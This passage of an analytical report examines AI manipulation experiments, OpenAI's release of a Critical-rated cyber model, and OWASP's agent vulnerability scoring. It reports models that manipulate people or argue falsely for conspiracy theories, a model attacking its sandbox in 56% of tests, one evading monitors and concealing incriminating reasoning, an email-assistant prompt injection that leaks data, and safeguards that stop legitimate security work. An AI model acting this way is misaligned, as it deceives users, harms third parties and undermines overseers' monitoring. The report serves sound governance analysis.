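That instruction limits what the experiments can show about manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion requires transparent goals, but neither chatbot revealed its goal. The experiments therefore compared two covert advocates, one of which was instructed to manipulate, and included none that disclosed its goal. They can't show how much of Gemini's influence would remain if it had persuaded people fairly. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, explaining that they call the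 outcome measure "persuasive" efficacy because it may reflect both persuasion and manipulation.

Google DeepMind had already used results from this research to assess Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the model was more effective than the non-AI baseline but not significantly more so than earlier models. The model did not reach the alert threshold, which is set slightly below the manipulation threshold, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the manipulation threshold either. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a chapter on manipulation, which includes independent external testing. Its part on misuse safeguards has sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm, but none on manipulation.

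### One skill, good and bad uses

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide a better test of the distinction because researchers have used the same kind of conversation for good and bad ends. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and two colleagues asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, responding to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

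Under Google DeepMind's definitions, that was rational persuasion with a good outcome. The 2026 experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a similar method to argue for and against the theories with people who were unsure about them. GPT-4o without its safeguards was about equally effective either way, but many of its claims in favor of the theories were false, which made much of that persuasion manipulation. The definitions classify most of these conversations sensibly, but they don't identify two separate skills, since the model relied on specific, relevant claims in both cases.

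Instructing the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its effect in favor of conspiracy theories by about 61%, which gives a rough idea of how much the falsehoods contributed. The remaining effect is harder to classify, because a model that selects true facts to suggest a false conclusion provides evidence, as a rational persuader does, but also misleads. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the features that contribute to harmful persuasion, so they would probably count at least some of this as manipulation. An automated fact-checker that examined one claim at a time would not flag it, since each claim is true.

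Research on politics points to the same overlap. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Models became up to 51% more persuasive with extra training for persuasion and up to 27% more persuasive with changes to their instructions. Personalization and model size mattered less. In Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the main factor was how rich in facts the responses were. They also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues in the US, Canada and Poland, in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

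Many of the models' factual claims were wrong, even though their factual style resembled rational persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer who trained a model only to win arguments could therefore make it more manipulative without intending to. But persuasion doesn't depend on falsehood, since GPT-4 Turbo was both accurate and effective at reducing belief in conspiracy theories.

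These results also reveal a gap in Google DeepMind's list of cues, which consists mainly of emotional and social pressure and includes no general cue for false or misleading factual claims. A response that supported a policy with an invented statistic would count as manipulative only if it also contained a listed cue, such as a false promise or an exaggerated danger. The list might therefore miss the kind of manipulation that matters most in political conversations with AI.

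### Can manipulation be measured separately from persuasiveness?

There is good evidence that manipulation is distinct from persuasiveness. In the policy experiments, Gemini was about equally persuasive in both conditions but used manipulative cues far more often in one of them. A company could count such cues to choose between two equally persuasive models. Manipulation also measurably changed the outcome in some settings. When Gemini promoted a supplement that participants had not initially preferred, 55% changed their preference with explicit steering, compared with 41% without it. Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories much more than its ability to refute them.

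The case against measuring manipulation separately from persuasion is that both may depend on the same capability. A model that is good at honest argument may become good at manipulation once it is allowed to lie. Its score on a test of manipulative capability would then rise whenever it got better at finding relevant evidence or explaining it clearly. Google DeepMind's published efficacy measure has this problem because it counts changed minds regardless of the method. The count of manipulative cues avoids it, but that count measures behavior under particular instructions and doesn't predict how many minds the model will change.

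On present evidence, testers can measure manipulative behavior separately from persuasion, at least in clear cases, but they can't do the same for manipulative capability. They could come closer by adding a fourth condition, in which the model states its goal openly and uses only accurate, balanced evidence. Subtracting the model's effect in this condition from its effect when unrestricted would give an estimate of what manipulation adds. The estimate would still depend on someone's judgment of which arguments were fair.

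Such an estimate could show which of two models is more manipulative, but not which is more dangerous. Suppose models A and B can each shift people 12 points towards a harmful choice by any means available. When limited to honest means, A still shifts them 10 points and B only 4. Manipulation adds 2 points for A and 8 for B, so B is the more manipulative model in this sense. But if both 12-point shifts lead to the same bad decisions, the models are equally dangerous, and a threshold based on severe harm should treat them alike.

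The separate measurement would be more useful for choosing a safeguard. Training model B to be honest would remove two thirds of its harmful effect, but only a sixth of model A's. For model A, the company would need to control who used it and for what purpose. It could do this without making the model less persuasive, since the framework requires an acceptable level of risk rather than a lower score on the test.

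## GPT-6 Astra: a cyber capability threshold crossed and the model released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, in September 2026. Two days earlier, it had rated the model's cybersecurity capability Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI added safeguards and limited the most advanced cyber functions to selected users, rather than trying to make Astra worse at finding security flaws.

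### Why the same skill helps attackers and defenders

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software is supposed to prevent, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it.

Attackers and defenders both start by searching code for mistakes and working out which ones are dangerous. Defenders often write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, shows how serious it is and lets them check later that the fix works. Their work differs only afterwards, when an attacker uses the exploit on someone's computer and a defender reports or repairs the flaw. A model may therefore be unable to distinguish an attacker's request to find flaws in a program from a defender's.

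A better model may not help attackers and defenders equally. An attacker may need only one flaw, whereas a defender has to deal with every flaw an attacker might find. But defenders can search their own code before they publish it, and one fix can protect millions of users. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage.

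### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI defines the framework's cybersecurity category as the ability to help with both "cyberdefense and cyberoffense", but the category's thresholds describe only attacks. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

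A model is Critical if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned that at this level a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

For High models, the safeguard guidelines include contributing to better tools and policies for cyberdefense. This safeguard is unusual because it uses the benefit of a capability to reduce its harm. The guidelines for Critical models contain only the instruction to halt development.

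### From suspicion to release

After OpenAI models other than Astra attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

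On 18 August, OpenAI said its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts, was still on hold. Smaller-scale training continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements for it. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

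The designation rested on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found and exploited two zero-days. In the expert-led assessments, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

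These results don't quite match the wording of the threshold, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems. But version 2 of the framework allows OpenAI to judge the evidence as a whole, and a company that waited until its model had broken into many critical systems would add the safeguards too late.

The published test scores also reflect the access given to approved security professionals. They don't measure what Astra will do for ordinary users, because it is trained to refuse their requests for exploits. Astra has the same capability with both groups, but the affordances differ.

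### A threshold that triggers safeguards

The Critical threshold changes what OpenAI has to do before it can continue developing or release a model with a given capability, but it doesn't forbid the capability. In November, two months after Astra's release, the company introduced a model trained specifically to find and confirm exploitable flaws, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that this model is also rated Critical.

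Astra's safeguards had to cover both misuse by malicious users and harmful actions the model might take without authorization. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra turned down 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated classifiers add further protection, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk.

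To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave its models very hard security tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra was more capable of attacks than Sol but, at least in these tests, less likely to attack without permission. A threshold based only on capability would not reflect that lower propensity.

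Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI cautioned in a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized version 2 for generally not saying how much assurance safeguards must provide. This matters for Astra because the framework doesn't settle whether a 91.5% refusal rate is strong evidence of safety or offers little protection against a determined attacker, who would simply try again.

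### Did OpenAI halt development?

The framework's instructions for Critical models were stricter than a general duty to be careful. This table compares them with what OpenAI did.

| Version 2 of the framework | OpenAI's actions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements and held back its largest training run, but continued some other training and testing |
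| Have sufficient safeguards during development, even if there are no plans to release the model | Added stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused work that did not comply |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a revision on 18 August, then designated Astra Critical under version 2 on 1 September |
| Release a model only if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Decided by 1 September that they did, and released Astra on 3 September |

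OpenAI slowed development considerably but did not stop it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, although the framework used the word "halt". The article also suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

There is a reasonable case that the halt never applied to Astra and that OpenAI therefore still followed the rule. The halt applies only until the company has specified the safeguards, which is easier than building them, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on the day it said Astra might be Critical. The work that continued was supposed to comply with those controls. Astra was also not officially Critical until 1 September, and by then OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient.

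That reading makes the instruction very weak, though, because a company that can delay the designation until it has finished the safeguards never has to halt. The framework partly prevents this by also requiring additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. But it doesn't specify whether a model that might already be Critical should trigger the halt.

It is also hard to check whether OpenAI met the Critical standard, because version 2 mentions the standard without defining it. OpenAI instead described its requirements in posts and the system card as it introduced them. This may have been unavoidable for a new kind of risk, but it meant the company was writing the standard while deciding whether Astra met it.

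### Access for defenders

OpenAI accounted for the benefit of Astra's cyber capability mainly by deciding who could use it. The framework calls this "trust-based access" and lists it among the safeguards against malicious users. A company that relies on it has to show that the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm. OpenAI provides this access through Daybreak, its two-level program for verified defenders.

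| Access | Users | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Ordinary customers | Defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, with exploit creation blocked |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified defenders | Common defensive work with OpenAI's main models; advanced work with Astra, after an initial period for a small group of testers |
| Daybreak Red | Approved customers with additional verification | Vulnerability research, security testing and confirmation of exploits, using specialized models such as GPT-6 Cyber |

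Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the general release. The system is meant to restore some of the benefit that refusals remove. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across leading AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* noted that in August OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber available at the Red level, a model it designed to "reduce refusals for certain higher-risk, dual-use cyber tasks".

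Restricted access makes sense for a dual property when users are easier to assess than their requests. A company that wants to test its own browser may send the same exploit request as a criminal, but the company can prove who it is. Vetting is meant to select a group with few malicious users, like the group in the invented example for which the persuasive model did more good than harm.

For a Critical model, however, a low share of malicious users may not be enough. If one attacker could cause a catastrophe, the harm from a single criminal who steals an approved customer's password could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of legitimate use. OpenAI therefore still needs to monitor approved users and protect the model's weights from theft.

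Vetting can also favor organizations that are already well defended. A large bank has a security team to apply for the program and use the results, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may lack both the time and the paperwork. OpenAI has tried to address this with a $1 billion commitment that prioritizes defenders with few resources, including water and electricity systems, local governments and open-source software, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, along with Daybreak access and technical help.

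### Legitimate work stopped by mistake

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and could also interrupt long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to security. When this happens in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops for customers who connect their own software to the model.

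OpenAI expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. If an attacker exploits one of those vulnerabilities in the meantime, the limits will have contributed to the kind of harm they were meant to prevent.

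The announcement includes no estimate of how often the safeguards would stop legitimate work, so outsiders can't compare that disruption with the attacks the safeguards prevent. OpenAI did report that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests in general, but that result concerns the model's own answers, not the separate monitoring system that can interrupt a task.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimated in August that its internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. It later added monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools. Honest users may therefore face higher prices or slower service, even if the monitor never interrupts them.

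### Found flaws and fixed flaws

AI is already helping defenders fix many more flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. According to Bot Mutiny, Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

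Other software has not benefited as quickly. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total had been marked as fixed.

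Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the maintainers have confirmed the report, written a fix, checked that it doesn't break anything else and released it, and users have installed it. Until then, the flaw is still there and more people know about it than before. Releasing the fix can also create danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong, then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

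Microsoft can do much of this work itself, since it employs the people who fix its products and controls update distribution. An AI company that finds a flaw in someone else's software has to wait for the maintainers, who may be a few volunteers with hundreds of other reports to read. When OpenAI announced the Critical rating, for example, it was still disclosing to maintainers the two zero-days that Astra had found on OpenAI's test.

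Neither Microsoft's total nor Anthropic's ledger directly measures the benefit. Many of the 4,866 reports may lead to fixes later, so the 4% figure probably understates the eventual benefit. Microsoft's total may overstate it, because attackers might never have targeted some of the flaws. A simple count also weights trivial and severe flaws equally, a problem that vulnerability scoring systems are designed to solve.

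The delay affects how benefit and harm grow as models improve. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws a month in a program whose maintainers can fix only 20. A better model that finds 200 may help them choose the 20 most dangerous, but they can still fix only 20, while attackers with the same model have twice as many flaws to choose from. Harm could then keep growing after the benefit has nearly leveled off, and a limit on capability would make sense under those conditions.

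However, AI models can also help maintainers fix more flaws by writing and testing patches. The water utilities that OpenAI supported, for example, used its help to develop patches and confirm that they worked while the systems kept running. If models speed up repair as much as discovery, a more capable model could remain a net benefit. This is also an argument for giving defenders access first, so that they have time to fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models, though the extra time helps only if they can repair the flaws they find.

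The cyber thresholds don't measure any of this. A test of whether a model can write exploits gives the same result whether maintainers fix flaws in a day or a year, although the speed of repair largely determines how much good or harm the model will do. GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, over five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is strong evidence of capability, but it doesn't show how many computers became safer.

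### The framework rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite and explained that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had only imagined when it wrote most of the framework in 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reported that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

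The company wants the new version to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to reflect the environments in which models operate. The second change would give more weight to affordances, such as a model's access to networks and tools, in a framework that has been organized around capabilities.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI aspired to make this documentation a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

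OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, although the company published an updated Model Spec in that period. The Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document from May, explains how OpenAI's practices meet legal requirements such as the EU's Code of Practice. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from containing models during research to preventing misuse after release.

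## OWASP's scoring system for AI agents: autonomy as an amplifier of severity

Security teams often use severity scores to decide which software flaws to fix first. The standard one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. The base score depends on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly this would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. If two flaws have the same effects, one that anyone on the internet can exploit without logging in scores higher than one that requires an administrator's account.

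The CVSS base score has no separate entry for how much the affected software acts on its own. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, gives the example of a flaw that exposes a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an AI agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore raises a flaw's CVSS score according to the features of the agent that contains it, including its autonomy.

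OWASP released version 0.8 of AIVSS on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It had planned to follow version 0.5 with version 1.0, but after more than 1,000 public comments it revised the scoring model and published version 0.8 instead. Versions 0.5 and 0.8 both combine a CVSS score with ten features of the agent and an adjustment for how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw.

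### The ten factors

OWASP calls the ten features "risk amplification factors". An assessor rates each one 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud services |
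| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Used for finding information, not for acting | Prompts directly drive plans and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete record of decisions | Partial records | Nobody can trace why it acted |
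| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between roles | Takes on new roles as it works |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

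Most of these are dual properties. People buy agents because they can act alone, use tools, remember earlier work and follow instructions in plain English. Opacity is an exception because hardly anyone benefits from not knowing why an agent deleted a file. AIVSS gives all ten properties the same weight.

Several of the factors, including autonomy and tools, are mainly affordances. Two companies can therefore get different scores for the same flaw in agents that run on the same model, which couldn't happen under a capability threshold.

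### The formula

OWASP calculates the score in two steps:

AARS = (10 − CVSS_Base) × (Factor_Sum ÷ 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS_Base + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

- CVSS_Base is the flaw's score under version 4.0 of CVSS.
- Factor_Sum is the total of the ten factor ratings, from 0 to 10.
- ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
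- AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the number of points that the agent's features add.
- Mitigation_Factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. The default is 1.00.

The assessor rounds the result to the nearest tenth and assigns it to a band: Low (0.1–3.9), Medium (4.0–6.9), High (7.0–8.9) or Critical (9.0–10.0).

The first step raises the flaw's CVSS score part of the way to 10. The second step reduces the total if the company has effective safeguards. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, which leaves a gap of 7.9. The ten factors add up to 6.5, so the agent's features add 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5 points, which brings the final score to 7.1, rated High.

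OWASP's formula adds the most points to the mildest flaws because their scores are furthest from the maximum of 10. OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but a multiplier would add the most to the worst flaws. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, a Factor_Sum of 9 raises the CVSS score of 9.4 by only half a point. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0, which has no security impact, would score 9.7 in an agent with every factor at 1.

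Because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so none can be rated High or Critical. The tool misuse example would fall from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score, although OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". OWASP describes the 0.67 factor for strong mitigation as provisional and plans to adjust it when organizations report how well their mitigations work.

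The formula may also count some features twice. OWASP tells assessors that the CVSS score should include damage to other systems the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. The factors for tools and multi-agent interactions then raise the score again.

### The same flaw in two agents

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to update its customer database. An attacker can make the agent alter records by hiding instructions in an email, and a working exploit exists. Suppose also that the flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, the nine factors other than autonomy add up to 4, and there are no mitigations. One version of the agent needs an employee to approve every action, and the other acts alone.

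| Step | Needs approval | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 |
| Factor_Sum | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Gap | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| AARS | 4 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.552 | 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94 |
| AIVSS before rounding | (6 + 1.552) × 1 = 7.552 | (6 + 1.94) × 1 = 7.94 |
| Final score | 7.6 (High) | 7.9 (High) |

Removing the human check raises the score by 0.3. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the repair has the same priority in both agents.

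Autonomy can add at most one point, because it is one of ten equally weighted factors and affects only the gap. In the tool misuse example, requiring approval for every action would leave the score at 9.9. In another of OWASP's examples, false data leads an autonomous water treatment agent to shut off a city's supply. Requiring approval there would lower the score from 9.2 to 8.9 and the band from Critical to High.

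These comparisons hold everything except autonomy constant, but a real approval step might also change other parts of the score. The CVSS base score depends partly on whether an attack needs someone other than the attacker to act, so an approval step might lower it. An assessor might also treat the step as a mitigation. In the invented example, that would reduce the 7.6 to 6.3 if the mitigation were partial and to 5.1 if it were strong. OWASP doesn't explain whether approval should count as low autonomy, as a mitigation or as both, and that choice affects the score more than the autonomy rating does.

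### A more valuable task

Now suppose the agent that acts alone has been correcting misspelled addresses, which saves the company $10,000 a year. The company gives it a new task, finding customers who were billed the wrong amount, which is worth $1 million a year. The agent uses the same database, tools and permissions, and an attacker could do the same damage as before.

The score is still 7.9 because the formula's only inputs are the CVSS score, the ten factors, the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor, and none of these has changed. It would also be 7.9 if the agent did nothing useful.

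If the value of an agent's task affected the severity score at all, it would probably raise it. CVSS has optional environmental metrics that reflect how important the affected system is to its owner. A company that came to depend on the billing agent might rate its database as more important, and the flaw as more severe. AIVSS is therefore context-dependent in a limited sense. It accounts for how people deploy an agent, but the agent's usefulness can affect the score only as something an attack would put at risk.

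### Arithmetic on ratings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore advises against averaging scores or using decimal places to rank flaws within a band. It considers the difference between two scores meaningful if they fall in different bands, as 6.8 and 7.2 do.

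This caveat covers what people do with the final score, but the formula already does arithmetic on ordinal ratings. Adding up the ten factors treats "partial" as half as bad as "full", and full autonomy as equal to full opacity. Suppose one agent has seven partial factors and another has three full ones. Their sums are 3.5 and 3, so the first agent gets the larger increase for the same flaw. If "partial" were worth 0.4, which would fit the rubric equally well, the first sum would be 2.8 and the order would reverse. The bands don't remove this problem, because the same arithmetic determines each flaw's band.

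OWASP is working on a decision tree that avoids the arithmetic. It is based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a few questions to reach a recommended response. An unfinished draft, with a placeholder for its introduction, is on the *AIVSS* page of CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates responses to software flaws.

The decision tree has three inputs: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much damage a compromise would do, and how much power the agent has. A "copilot" needs human oversight and can't run code, a "specialist" has significant autonomy in one area, and a "prime mover" has broad autonomy and can direct other systems. An "out-of-cycle" update comes sooner than the normal schedule.

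| Exploitation | Impact | Copilot | Specialist | Prime mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| None known | Significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None known | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public exploit | Contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public exploit | Significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
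| Public exploit | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Contained | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Significant | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

Changing a copilot into a prime mover makes the response one step more urgent in eight of the nine rows. In the database example, an agent that needs approval would probably count as a copilot, and one that acts alone as a specialist. If the exploit is public and the impact significant, that difference would move the repair from scheduled to out-of-cycle, so autonomy affects the decision here although it didn't change the AIVSS band.

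The tree doesn't account for an agent's benefits either. Its impact input includes how critical the affected systems are to an organization's mission, so repairs to a more useful agent may again be rated more urgent.

### Repairs and restrictions

Severity scores can reasonably leave out benefit because they exist to rank repairs. A patch for the database agent would stop the attack without making the agent less useful, so the agent's value is no reason to postpone the patch and may be a reason to hurry. A team that lowered the scores of its most valuable agents would repair them last.

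This defence works as long as the remedy is a patch. But when the agent's features add far more to the score than the flaw does, OWASP advises companies to "constrain the agentic deployment context" instead of concentrating on the flaw. They could reduce the agent's autonomy, restrict its tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight. The advice makes sense for attacks that exploit an agent's tendency to follow instructions in ordinary text, since developers have no complete patch for these. But each restriction can also remove some of the benefit, and the score doesn't measure how much.

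OWASP also intends the scores to inform larger decisions, such as whether a company keeps using an agent, limits its features or withdraws it, and how much review a committee decides an agent needs before release. In the example, the committee would see a score of 7.9 for both the $10,000 task and the $1 million task.

As in NIST's guidance, an agent's usefulness can still affect how much risk a company tolerates, because OWASP has business stakeholders define acceptable levels of risk. OWASP also recommends a governance board that includes a product leader or someone in a similar role, but it provides no method for comparing usefulness with risk.

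### Excessive agency

OWASP takes a different approach in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software built on large language models. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers agents with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they should have. Functions and permissions are excessive when they are "not needed for the intended operation of the system", so the limit on them depends on what the agent is for.

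OWASP's example is an assistant that summarizes a person's email. It needs to read messages, but the developer has installed a plugin that can also send them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by installing a plugin that can only read, by giving the assistant read-only access to the account, or by making the user press "send" on every message. The first two wouldn't make the assistant any less useful for summarizing email, since that doesn't require sending any.

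AIVSS would give the same tools rating to two assistants that can send email, even if only one needs to. The test for excessive agency distinguishes between them, so it's better for finding restrictions that reduce risk without reducing benefit.

Autonomy is harder to judge this way. OWASP's example of excessive autonomy is an agent that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation, and its remedy is to require human approval for "high-impact actions". Whether an action needs approval then depends more on its consequences than on the needs of the task. An agent that clears out old files overnight has to delete them while its user is asleep, but under OWASP's advice it would still have to wait for approval.

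The test also checks only whether a task requires a permission, not whether the task is worth doing. An agent that posts fake reviews needs permission to post, so the test wouldn't count that permission as excessive. Even when a task is useful, the test doesn't show whether its benefits outweigh the risks of the permissions it needs.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, published on 4 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives the same three causes: excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition has an appendix that maps its risks to AIVSS.

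*The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ranking gave three quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one quarter to 6,639 recorded incidents. In an OWASP press release (2026), Michael Bargury, one of the leaders of AIVSS, called excessive agency the risk on which experts and the incident data agree most clearly. Bargury also co-founded Zenity, a company that backs the list. The incidents are evidence that agents with too much access cause harm, but incident counts leave out the uses that went well.

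### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), grade an agent by the role its user plays.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and carry out the work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
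| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks for approval in certain situations |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch and stop it |

They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer could build a very capable agent that acts only when its user tells it to, or a weak one that runs without supervision. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 framework graded autonomy by what a model could do. Separating autonomy from capability lets a developer ask how much autonomy a task needs, even after choosing the most capable model available.

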